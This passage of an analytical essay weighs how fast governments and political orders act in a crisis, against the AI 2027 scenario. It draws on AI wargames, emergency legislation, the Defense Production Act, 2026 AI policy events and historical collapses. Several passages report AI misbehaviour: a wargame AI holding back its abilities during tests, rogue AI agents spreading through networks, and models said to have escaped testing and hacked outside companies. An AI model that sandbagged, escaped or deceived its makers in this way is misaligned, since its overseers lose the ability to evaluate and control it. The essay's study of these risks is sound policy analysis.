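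The organisers noticed that every run of their game had ended in escalation between the United States and China. The runs shared a set of rules adapted from the *AI 2027* exercise, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence. The organisers didn't offer the game as a prediction. They called their starting forecast amateur, and would rewrite the rules to keep players focused on animals rather than the AI race.

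### Exercises with officials

RAND, an American research organisation with long experience of wargaming, runs a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do every intellectual task a human can. RAND says on its page for the *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* that it has run hundreds of simulations. They last two hours and need no preparation. Ten to sixteen people usually play the president's most senior security advisers, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.

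*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs, beginning in spring 2025, of the "Robot Insurgency" scenario. In the scenario, a cyberattack hijacks vehicles, drones and robots across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. At first, the players don't know who is responsible. In the second turn, set one week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are now spreading through computer systems worldwide.

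The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had done it, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. Mobilising against China and working closely with it in the same week would be very hard, so all four groups wanted to know who was responsible before committing to either. They found some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

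In any compressed scenario, an AI crisis could push two rivals towards war or towards a deal, and for some time neither government may know which response fits. The exercise can't show how long that uncertainty would last, because its script provides the answer after a week. A real investigation might take months or never reach a firm conclusion.

The officials among the players were also less confident about government than the Washington game suggests. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government principals or staff, and the rest were analysts. Across the exercises, many participants thought that existing capabilities would be inadequate for such an attack, and that a rogue AI which had already spread so widely might be nearly impossible to deal with. Private companies have much of the expertise the government would need, and much of the information about what the AI is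 doing on their networks. Participants wanted a plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems, and said the United States had neither worked one out nor built the means to carry it out.

A later series of exercises used a different crisis, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus that causes a pandemic. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten of these exercises, which had 119 participants, including senior officials. In spring 2025, the Canadian think tank CIGI hosted a similar full-day exercise with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, recommends that governments start assessing the most challenging scenarios immediately, partly because there may be little time.

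Officials take short timelines seriously enough to rehearse them, which is some evidence that they would recognise a crisis sooner than they otherwise would, but not that the timelines are right. The RAND scenarios are set only 12 to 18 months ahead because the researchers wanted to explore a crisis in the near future.

### The clock

When half an hour of play stands for one to three months, a wargame runs roughly 1,500 to 4,400 times faster than real time. The game would be unplayable without this compression, but it is a mistake to use the result to date real events.

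Suppose a treaty between rivals really takes five years to negotiate. In a game with at most eight turns of three months, the players will either fail to get a treaty or get one in under two years. The average time to a treaty, taken over the games that produced one, would therefore be under two years however long real treaties take. A medical trial that stops after a month has the same problem if its doctors average the recovery times only of patients who have already recovered.

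Turns also make governments in a wargame busier than real ones. A real cabinet may spend three months waiting for a report, but a player who did that would waste half an hour and bore the other players. So every actor tends to do something notable in every turn. With six actors and eight turns, that makes 48 notable actions in at most two years, many of them responses to one another.

Short turns don't always make events look faster than they are, though. Negotiators who would have had three months to work out an inspection scheme get a few minutes, and they may have to deal with a cyberattack at the same time. Simple, dramatic moves such as a strike or an export ban fit into a turn much better than a long technical agreement. Such games therefore probably exaggerate the speed of unilateral action and may understate what patient diplomats could achieve.

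### Players who have read the plot

The recommended reading for the Montreal session is *AI 2027*, so a player acting as president starts the game knowing that AI is about to take over AI research, that China may steal the model and that the AI may be deceiving its makers. In the scenario, the White House doesn't understand what is happening until August 2027. At Anthropic, about a year passed between the start of the research speed-up and METR's report on it. A game in which everyone starts out informed omits this kind of delay.

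Players can also declare an action without having to carry it out. A player can say "We unplug the servers" and move on, but in reality lawyers would have to find the authority for it, somebody would have to locate the servers, and owners in dozens of countries would have to comply or be forced to. A good referee can rule that this takes time, and in the Washington game it took a few months. But the referee has to guess the delay on the spot, usually with no data on how long comparable orders have taken. One player in an AI Futures game complained about this, wishing for accurate responses to the players' more creative strategies instead of what the game master had time to improvise.

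People who take part in AI wargames also tend to think AI matters a great deal. RAND tried to correct for this by inviting officials from many agencies, including some with no technical background, but it also relied on recommendations from people it had already invited and sought out policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. A real crisis would involve many officials who had never thought about AI and who had other crises to attend to.

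The referee's beliefs matter most on questions where nobody has experience to check them against. In the "Optimal China" game, AI systems gained a lot of power through persuasion, because past a certain level of ability every important person needed an AI adviser. The participant who played both games was unsure whether real AIs would be as persuasive. If the referee had thought them half as persuasive, the same moves might have led to a different ending.

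The wargames and *AI 2027* also support each other less than they appear to. The team's early games helped shape the scenario. Later games take their pace of AI progress from it, and someone from the team often referees them. When a later game produces a crisis on a similar schedule, it mostly confirms that the organisers' assumptions were consistent. To learn something about speed, the organisers would have to run the same game with AI progress at a fifth of the pace, or with a referee who expects governments to act slowly, and see which events still happened.

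### What games can find

Defenders of wargames don't use them to measure probabilities or durations, which answers much of this criticism. The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped design crisis games during the Cold War, argued that no one, however clever, can list the things that would never occur to them. Opponents in a game can think of some of those things. Smith and colleagues similarly defend their exercises as a way to explore a problem when nobody yet knows which factors matter or how they are related.

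AI games have produced several such surprises. In one AI Futures exercise, all the AIs were misaligned, and they refused to build superintelligence because they didn't think they could control it. That could stall a takeoff for a reason unrelated to chips or diminishing returns. In another game, the American AI was secretly well-behaved but held back its abilities whenever its makers tested them. The other players were horrified and assumed it was plotting. Its player later explained that it had been trying to ensure a smooth transition.

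In the "Optimal China" game, missiles destroyed data centres and with them much of the world's computing power, which made Taiwan more important as the largest source of new chips. As a hypothetical example, if the world's stock of computing power equals 40 months of Taiwan's production, one more month adds 2.5 percent. If strikes destroy three quarters of the stock, a month adds 10 percent. An attack meant to slow the race could therefore give both sides a new reason to fight over the island.

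These games identify possible events, some of which would slow a compressed scenario down and others speed it up, but they don't show how likely a misaligned AI is to hesitate or a government is to bomb data centres. They are also far from exhaustive. When a reader of *AI 2027* suggested strategies its characters could have tried, a member of the team agreed that they were plausible and admitted that no player had ever used them, perhaps for lack of imagination.

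Wargames seem most useful for studying the speed of events as a way to find which steps depend on others. The RAND players showed that a government may have to identify an attacker before it can do almost anything else. People who investigate cyberattacks are better placed to estimate how long that takes.

### Games played by language models

One run of a game tells us little, but language models can run it hundreds of times quickly. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) presents Snow Globe, a system in which language models play the characters, referee the moves, or both. A tabletop exercise about an AI incident that might take a small group of people twenty minutes or more ran in under a minute. In another test, two invented countries quarrelled over a province. When both leaders had instructions to avoid war at all costs, armed conflict broke out in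 1 of 20 runs. It broke out in 4 runs with one hawkish leader and in 14 with two.

Running a game many times shows how much a single result depends on chance. Even with two hawks, 6 of the 20 runs had no armed conflict, so a group of humans who played once could easily have come away with the wrong impression. Hogan and Brennen warn against putting much faith in the raw percentages. The user also sets the timescale. The referee has to describe what happens "in the next month", or in whatever other period the user types in, and each run of the province game was a single move lasting a year. Even a thousand runs would only make the results more precise for the timescale the user had chosen.

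Government interest has grown since. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a joint research project on Snow Globe between the CIA and In-Q-Tel, the investment organisation that serves American intelligence agencies. In November 2025, a language model played Russia against NATO defence attachés in an imaginary Arctic crisis. According to the report on that game, the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), the AI made coherent moves that put realistic pressure on the allies, including economic coercion and sabotage that Russia could deny, but it was weaker on leaders' psychology and institutional friction. Friction is a large part of what makes states slow, so a simulated government without it will tend to act too quickly, and running the simulation more often won't correct that error.

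### Vietnam and a flu pandemic

Very few wargames can be checked against what happened next. Two American ones that can were more accurate about what would go wrong than about when it would happen.

In the 1960s the Pentagon ran a series of wargames on Vietnam called SIGMA. In SIGMA II-64, played in September 1964, senior officials considered what would follow if the United States bombed North Vietnam. In the game, the bombing failed to break the North's will. Hanoi kept supporting the war in the South, and the Americans were drawn towards sending ground troops. The actual sustained bombing campaign began in March 1965, the first marine combat units landed the same month, and the North did not give in.

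The game was right about the mechanism some six months early, but the government went ahead anyway, even though several of the people who made the policy had access to the result and some had played. This gives reason to doubt that a government will change course quickly because an exercise has revealed a danger. Games are also bad at showing how long a government can take to abandon a failing strategy, as in Vietnam, where American combat troops stayed until 1973, because players can drop theirs at the end of the day without losing face.

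The US health department ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019, with other federal agencies and a dozen states. In the scenario, a new strain of influenza starts in China and spreads to the United States, where the planners projected 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths. Participants were confused about which agency was in charge, and they ran into shortages of money, protective equipment and ventilators. Much of this happened again when COVID-19 arrived a few months later.

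The exercise was less helpful on timing. Its main phase, four days in August, began with the virus already spreading in the United States, so officials skipped the weeks in which a government is unsure whether it has an emergency. AI games that open with everyone aware of the takeoff skip the same period.

The most useful evidence about speed came after the exercise. By August 2019 officials had a list of weaknesses, based on a scenario close to what later happened, and about seven months later most were still there. RAND's players asked for response plans and secure backup systems to be ready before an AI crisis begins. If a takeoff lasts nine to thirteen months, as in *AI 2027*, a government that starts on such a list when the takeoff begins may well still be working on it when the takeoff ends.

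## How quickly governments act in an emergency

In *AI 2027*, the White House realizes how fast AI research is moving in August 2027, and by November the president has merged most American AI computing power into one project. Three months is very fast for a government, though governments have sometimes rewritten surveillance law, rescued a banking system or told most of a country to stay at home in less time.

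A government's response involves three delays. The recognition delay lasts from the start of the problem until the people in charge realize it exists. The decision delay lasts until they have chosen what to do and have the legal power to do it. The implementation delay lasts until the decision takes practical effect. In most of the famous examples of fast government, it was the decision delay that was short.

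### Emergency laws and slow ones

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Justice Department had a proposal ready about a week after the attacks, partly because it had asked for some of the same powers in the 1990s. Using the new powers could take much longer. The FBI didn't obtain its first order under the act's best-known section, which covers business records, until May 2004.

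The bank rescue of 2008 was faster but nearly failed. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, went bankrupt on September 15. Five days later the Treasury, which had sketched an emergency plan for the banks in April, sent Congress a three-page proposal for $700 billion. The House of Representatives rejected the bill on September 29, and the Dow Jones share index fell by 777 points that day. The House passed a revised version on October 3, and Bush signed it within hours.

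Most American lockdowns in March 2020 needed no new law. On March 19, California's governor used existing emergency powers to order residents to stay at home, and governors of around forty states had done the same by early April. Congress passed the CARES Act, a relief package of about $2.2 trillion, two weeks after President Trump declared a national emergency. Britain's Coronavirus Act became law six days after it was introduced, and officials had based much of it on a bill they had drafted earlier for an influenza pandemic.

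| Case | Start of the count | Result | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARES Act | National emergency, March 13, 2020 | Signed March 27, 2020 | 14 |
| Bank rescue | Lehman's failure, September 15, 2008 | Signed October 3, 2008 | 18 |
| USA PATRIOT Act | Attacks of September 11, 2001 | Signed October 26, 2001 | 45 |
| Department of Homeland Security | Attacks of September 11, 2001 | Signed November 25, 2002 | 440 |
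| EU AI Act | Proposal of April 21, 2021 | In force August 1, 2024 | 1,198 |

These counts leave out most of the time it took to recognise each emergency. Chinese authorities reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on December 31, 2019, 73 days before Trump's declaration. Recognising the emergency took about five times as long as passing the relief package. In the financial crisis, the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds in August 2007 because it could no longer value their American mortgage assets. Counted from that freeze, the rescue took 421 days.

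The EU AI Act shows how long a detailed rulebook takes when there is no emergency. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months after the European Commission proposed the act, and lawmakers then had to add rules for general-purpose AI models, which the proposal lacked. Most of the act's obligations began to apply only after it came into force, starting in February 2025.

After the September 11 attacks, the US government took much longer to reorganise its agencies than to give existing officials new powers through the PATRIOT Act. A national commission had recommended an agency similar to the Department of Homeland Security early in 2001, but Bush at first preferred a small White House office, and Congress then spent months arguing over the new department's employment rules. Most of the 22 agencies that had to move into the department did so in March 2003, almost 18 months after the attacks.

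The November merger in *AI 2027* is a reorganisation too, since the president has to combine the computing power of six companies. It might still be quicker than creating a department, because a company can hand over computing power without moving its chips, by letting someone else's programs run on them. Combining the companies' staff, security rules and half-finished training runs would be slower.

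### What the fast cases had in common

In each of the fast cases, everyone could see the shock. Television showed the towers falling, and share prices and death counts came out daily. Officials also had a draft or an existing legal power to work from, and the new laws gave them wide discretion over the details, so Congress didn't have to settle everything first. The Treasury, for example, asked for its $700 billion to buy troubled mortgage assets but then bought shares in banks instead. On October 13, 2008, ten days after Bush signed the law, the Treasury secretary met with the heads of nine large banks, and they all accepted government money that day.

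That meeting is the closest real precedent for the merger in *AI 2027*. A few executives agreed in one afternoon to something that would have taken years if they had fought it. But the Treasury asked for far less than the president does in the scenario. It bought shares without ordinary voting rights and left the banks' managers in charge.

A common enemy helped lawmakers act quickly in 2001 and 2020. There wasn't one in 2008, when many voters blamed the banks that the bill would rescue. That bill was the only one of the three to fail its first vote, but it later passed, so a common enemy probably helps but isn't necessary.

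Looking only at laws that passed quickly also makes shocks seem more powerful than they are. In December 2012, a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School. A bill to extend background checks on gun buyers had been drafted and had the support of the president and most of the public, but it failed in the Senate 124 days after the shooting. Many shocks like this lead to no law, so most people don't think of them when judging how quickly governments act.

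### Whether an intelligence explosion would look like an emergency

A software intelligence explosion would be hard to see at first because it would consist of researchers and AIs inside a company getting more done each week. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect this to widen the gap between what a company has and what the public knows. In their scenario, OpenBrain cites the danger of its AI's research skills as a reason to tell the public less. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report are an early sign of this.

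The shock may have to come from something else, such as a leak, an accident or an attack. Several events in 2026 could have supplied it. By May, new models with strong hacking skills had made AI safety much more visible in Washington, where people were discussing government oversight of model releases, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*. In July, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped internal testing and hacked outside companies, according to *AISN #78*. An escape is easier to understand than a progress multiplier, but the White House and the leading AI companies didn't sign a safety agreement until the end of September.

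The enemy would also be unclear. Depending on whom officials listened to, the threat could be China, a reckless company or the AI itself, and each calls for a different response. A government afraid of China would want the leading company to go faster, while one afraid of the AI would want the company to stop. Officials didn't face that kind of choice after the September 11 attacks.

Legal power and executive discretion might be less of an obstacle in an AI emergency. The United States already has a law that lets the president give orders to companies, and the president uses that law in *AI 2027*.

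### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Its strongest surviving powers are in Title I. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two of them. The first lets the government make a company fill a defence order before its other orders. Agencies use this power routinely, including for software. The second lets the president make a company accept a contract, and lets him allocate goods, services and facilities on almost any terms he thinks national defence requires.

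The power to allocate facilities, read literally, might cover data centres. A president could argue that AI chips are scarce and direct most of their capacity to one project. But the government has barely used this power since the Korean War, and courts have become sceptical of agencies that claim vast authority from vague wording. Rozenshtein thinks a demand is harder to defend the further it goes beyond priority access to a product the company already sells. An order to close a company's research programme would go far beyond that.

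The original Title II of the Defense Production Act let the government requisition property, but it lapsed on June 30, 1953, according to Congressional Research Service testimony (2024). A president who wanted to take over data centres outright would now need a new law or a bold reading of the act's allocation power.

The president can at least decide quickly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), he must find that the material in question is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't meet its needs without serious disruption to the civilian market. He could sign such a finding in a day. A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026 would also require a declared emergency before he used Title I. This may not restrain him much, since he can declare a national emergency himself.

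A more mundane obstacle is that most of the act keeps expiring. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, by the count of the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, and let it lapse in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new contracts with priority status, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. According to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026), the president signed a stopgap law on September 2, 2026, that extends both government funding and the act only until December 11.

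One part of the act doesn't expire, and it may suit the scenario best. It lets companies make voluntary agreements with the government's approval and gives them a defence against antitrust suits over actions taken to carry out those agreements. Trump seems to have used this part in a memorandum on munitions on June 11, 2026. The Jerusalem Post quotes the memorandum's finding that conditions may pose "a direct threat to the national defense", which the act requires before the government holds talks with industry on such agreements. If the AI companies wanted to merge their projects, this would be a sounder legal basis than Title I, though the government couldn't use it to compel a company that refused.

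Even a willing company needs time to carry out an order. On March 27, 2020, Trump used the Defense Production Act to order General Motors to make ventilators. The company had already begun work with a ventilator maker, but it didn't finish delivering the 30,000 the government bought until the end of August.

### How courts could delay a seizure

A company that thought an order was unlawful would probably comply under protest, because refusal is a crime, and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order. Rozenshtein points out that courts can sometimes grant one within days. If a judge granted one, the chips would stay with their owners while the case continued.

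On April 8, 1952, with a strike about to begin during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel industry. He relied on his general powers as president rather than on the Defense Production Act. A district judge ruled against him after 21 days. An appeals court then let the government keep the mills while the case continued, and the Supreme Court ended the seizure on June 2 in a 6–3 ruling.

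The courts moved quickly, but the government still held the mills for 55 days. That would matter little in ordinary times, but at the multiplier of 25 that OpenBrain has reached by August 2027, 55 days equals almost four years of algorithmic research by unaided humans. Whoever controls the chips during the lawsuit could make gains that the final ruling could not fully reverse. *AI 2027* is therefore right that a court might act too late, but a restraining order in the first week would have the opposite effect, because the government would then have to wait for the ruling.

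### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The United States had a small test of this in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the military use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. On Tuesday, February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act if the company didn't give way by Friday. Anthropic didn't, and by Friday the administration had apparently dropped that threat. Instead, according to Lawfare, a legal affairs site, it announced a government-wide ban on Anthropic's products and named the company a supply-chain risk. Republic World (2026) quotes Trump's order that every federal agency "immediately cease all use of Anthropic's technology".

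The decision took three days. The government could make it quickly because it was mostly telling its own agencies what they could buy and use. The administration never tested whether it could force Anthropic to change the terms on which it sold Claude, let alone to retrain the model. Forcing Anthropic to do so would have been much closer to the control that the government gets in *AI 2027*.

The courts took months to rule on the lawsuits. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). On September 25, an appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon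 case*, October 2026). In mid-November, more than eight months after the ban, the appeals ruling still stood, and the two courts had reached opposite results.

The episode supports the scenario's assumption that courts often defer to the president on national security, since the appeals judges accepted the government's argument. It weakens the assumption that companies will cooperate. Other leading AI companies had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, but one company's refusal still led to a long fight. The merger in *AI 2027* needs the consent of five companies. If each independently had a 90 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all five would agree is about 59 percent, and at 80 percent each it falls to 33 percent. Real companies would watch one another, so their decisions wouldn't be independent, and a credible threat might persuade all five at once.

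### The alarm of September 2026

In *AI 2027*, a whistleblower's leak in October 2027 leads to a new oversight committee and a decisive vote within a month. In reality, a similar sequence began a year earlier. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that on the evening of September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet.

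Politicians reacted within days. By September 12, three senators were backing a bill to let federal regulators demand safety tests and block catastrophically risky models. One of them, Ted Cruz, had spent the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) also reports that members of one recent Congress introduced more than 150 bills on AI and none became law, which is a reason not to expect too much from a bill.

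President Trump acted on September 29, three weeks after Coxon's post, when six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that he called "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight but leaves the companies to police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive called it only "a start". On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

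The timing fits *AI 2027* surprisingly well, but the committee in that scenario can decide whether a company keeps using its most powerful AI. The accord gives no one that power, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering making it legally binding. The accord was reached quickly partly because it required so little. The bank rescue involved the same trade-off between speed and stricter terms, as the banks agreed in an afternoon to a deal that left their managers in place.

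A company, OpenAI, took the firmest action that autumn. It had announced a two-week pause in some of its training on August 18, Axios (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI (November 2026) writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

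If officials want a company to stop and its executives agree, the company could carry out the decision in under a minute. Taking over a company's AI work and running it well would take far longer. But a company can also recognise a danger and fail to act on it. According to Basu, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

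### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

The latest test of how quickly governments act was a technical discovery, which resembles an intelligence explosion more than a resignation does. Anthropic and OpenAI were each trying out models they had not yet released when they discovered, independently, that some of the cryptographic methods behind internet security have mathematical weaknesses. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that they had made the discoveries "in recent months", had promptly told the government, and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

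The public part took less than a week, and it was untidy. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, trace it day by day:

- On Monday, November 30, Anthropic disclosed a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards, which outside experts considered impractical. It was unrelated to the weaknesses that the companies had reported privately.
- On Wednesday, the National Security Agency called for an immediate speed-up of encryption upgrades, and eight technology companies backed it. The same day, the agency joined a separate statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".
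- On Saturday, the companies and the administration issued coordinated statements to calm people down, after Bitcoin had plunged and even security experts had struggled to judge the danger.

Officials could tell everyone what to do because encryption standards unaffected by the new weaknesses already existed. In 2016, the US standards agency began looking for encryption that could withstand quantum computers, and it published its first finished standards in 2024. Without that work, the government could have warned people but would have had no fix to offer. No comparable finished standards exist for controlling a superintelligence.

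Even with the remedy ready, putting it in place will take months. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Both are rich companies with strong technical staff and strong reasons to hurry, so banks, hospitals and small government offices will probably need longer.

### From noticing to control in three months

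Here is how long the American responses of 2026 took:

| Response | Time |
|---|---|
| Pentagon's threat to Anthropic, then the ban | 3 days |
| Coxon's post to a Senate bill | 4 days |
| Anthropic's first cryptography disclosure to the coordinated statements | 5 days |
| Coxon's post to the White House accord | 21 days |
| Ban on Anthropic to the conflicting court rulings | 6 to 7 months |
| Cryptography warning to the two companies' planned switch | Up to 7 months |

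Once the White House is convinced, the three months in *AI 2027* are enough to reach a decision, halt a company's work, or arrange a merger that every company accepts. Taking over even one large company against its will would probably take longer, unless the government seized the chips first and the courts let it keep them during the case. Governments have rarely tried this in peacetime, so the steel seizure and the fight with Anthropic are weak evidence for an exact number of months.

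Slow recognition is the bigger problem for the scenario's timetable, because the scenario's three months start only when the White House understands what is happening. If AI went from automated coding to superintelligence in nine months, a delay like the 73 days of early 2020 would take up about a quarter of that time. A delay as long as the year before METR's report on Anthropic would take up all of it.

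The cryptography case gives some reason to expect a shorter delay, because the companies told the government about the weaknesses before the public knew. But they did so voluntarily, and they are withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't check how promptly they reported them. A company might also be slower to report that its own research had suddenly sped up, since the government would likely respond by ordering it to slow down or share its lead.

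## How quickly states and political orders have collapsed or been remade

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the Chinese government falls around 2030 and a US-led world government forms, which is a bigger change than a government taking over its AI companies. Political orders have changed this completely within months. East Germany ceased to exist 328 days after it opened its border, the Soviet Union broke up 130 days after an attempted coup began, and the Syrian government fell in 11 days.

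These counts cover only the fast phase, the days or months in which the visible change happens. The fast phase follows a build-up, the years in which pressure for the change accumulates. If a fast collapse always needs a long build-up, an AI takeoff that lasts a year won't bring down a stable state by itself.

### German unification, step by step

On the evening of November 9, 1989, a member of East Germany's ruling Politburo told a press conference that citizens could travel abroad freely. When a reporter asked when this would take effect, he said immediately, as far as he knew. The Politburo had meant people to start applying for visas the next day. Crowds went to the crossings in Berlin, and guards who had no clear orders let them through before midnight.

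When the Berlin Wall opened on November 9, 1989, neither German government had a plan for quick unification. Nineteen days later the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, published a ten-point plan for closer ties that contained no dates, and his circle was expecting unification to take five to ten years. But by January 1990 about 2,000 people a day were leaving East Germany, and its government and opposition agreed to move a free election from May 6 to March 18. The Alliance for Germany, which had formed only six weeks before the vote and campaigned for fast unification, won 192 of the 400 seats.

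| Date | Step | Days since the Wall opened |
|---|---|---|
| March 18, 1990 | Free election in East Germany | 129 |
| May 18 | The two states sign a treaty on currency union | 190 |
| July 1 | The West German mark replaces the East German one | 234 |
| August 31 | The two states sign the Unification Treaty | 295 |
| September 12 | The Two Plus Four Treaty settles Germany's status abroad | 307 |
| October 3 | Unification | 328 |
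| March 15, 1991 | Two Plus Four Treaty enters into force | 491 |
| August 31, 1994 | The last Russian troops leave | 1,756 |

The two German states couldn't settle unification entirely by themselves, because the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had defeated Germany in 1945 and still held legal rights over it. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Treaty on the Final Settlement with Respect to Germany* notes that the four powers had never made a peace treaty with Germany. In February 1990 the six governments agreed to negotiate as "two plus four", and seven months later they had a treaty. It fixed Germany's borders, limited its armed forces, arranged for Soviet troops to leave and let the united country stay in NATO, according to the summary in German History in Documents and Images' *Two-Plus-Four Treaty on Germany* (1990).

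The hardest of these points was NATO, which Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, conceded in July. West Germany also promised about 12 billion marks to help move the Soviet troops home and house them. By the time the foreign ministers met in Moscow to sign, little remained to argue about. According to a declassified American cable from the National Security Archive, they made only general remarks and expressed satisfaction with the process.

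The Soviet Union didn't finish ratifying the treaty until March 1991, but the four powers avoided the wait by suspending their rights over Germany from the day of unification.

German reunification is the best evidence that political change can happen as fast as a compressed scenario requires. Within a year, East Germany, an industrial country of 16 million people, changed its currency, laws and government, and the Soviet Union, a nuclear superpower, gave up its most important ally without a war. The leaders involved had expected this to take several times as long.

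### The Soviet Union and Syria

On August 18, 1991, a group of senior Soviet officials detained Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea, and the next day they announced that they had taken over. They wanted to stop a treaty, due for signing on August 20, that would have turned the Soviet Union into a looser federation. The coup collapsed within three days, and the authority of the central government collapsed with it. Ukraine's parliament declared independence on August 24, and more than 90 percent of those who voted in a referendum on December 1 approved. A week later the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus signed an agreement stating that the Soviet Union no longer existed. Gorbachev resigned on December 25, and the union formally ended the next day. (In the same autumn, he and the American president, George H. W. Bush, announced large nuclear reductions without negotiating a treaty.)

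Syria's government fell even faster, in less than two weeks. On November 27, 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham attacked from the northwest. They took most of Aleppo, one of the country's two largest cities, within three days. On December 8 they entered Damascus and President Bashar al-Assad fled, ending more than fifty years of rule by his family. The civil war had begun in March 2011, and the front lines had barely moved since a ceasefire in 2020. But support for the government had weakened. Assad's ally Russia was fighting in Ukraine, Israel had badly weakened his Lebanese ally Hezbollah, and many of his soldiers no longer thought the government worth dying for.

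### Why people don't see it coming

Collapses like these tend to surprise even people with strong reasons to watch for them. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) gives earlier examples from Iran. In September 1977, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure, 16 months before he fled the country. In December 1978, shortly before Ayatollah Khomeini replaced the Shah, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him in when his French visa expired in April.

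The economist Kuran attributes the surprise to preference falsification, which means misrepresenting in public what one privately wants. Opposing a strong government is dangerous, so people who dislike it keep quiet and cannot tell how many others feel the same way.

In his model, the government's position is 0 on a political scale and the opposition's is 1. A person's private view, *x*, is somewhere between them, and *S* is the share of the public that openly supports the opposition. Taking a side brings rewards that grow with the number of people on it, such as safety and company. It also brings the comfort of being honest, which is greater the closer the side is to the person's private view. A person sides with the opposition when

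*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)

Here *F* and *f* are the rewards for siding with the opposition and the government, and *N* is the value of honesty. As *S* rises, the left side of the inequality grows and the right side shrinks. Each person therefore has a threshold, the level of open opposition at which they would switch sides. People who hate the government most have the lowest thresholds. The model also weights people by influence, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region.

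In 1991 Kuran applied the idea to Eastern Europe, with an example of ten people. One of them will protest alone, and the others wait until open opposition reaches their threshold:

| Case | Thresholds of the ten people (%) | Open opposition ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10% |
| One person's threshold falls from 20 to 10 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 90% |
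| The same fall, where a third person needs 30 instead of 20 | 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 20% |

In the second row, the lone protester is now enough to bring out a second person. Each new protester then brings out another, until only the most loyal person has not joined. In the last row, the protest stops growing at two people because nobody has a threshold of 20. Before the change, an observer would have seen one protester in ten in either society and could not have told which was about to have a revolution.

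Protests in the East German city of Leipzig grew in much this way. About 70,000 people marched on Monday, October 9, 1989, and the security forces, which had prepared to stop them, held back. Roughly 120,000 marched the next Monday, and more the week after. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes a related model by the political scientist Susanne Lohmann, in which a protest's size matters less than how far it exceeds expectations. A protest that is larger than expected reveals how many others are unhappy, so it can grow explosively even from a small start.

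### What hidden preferences leave out

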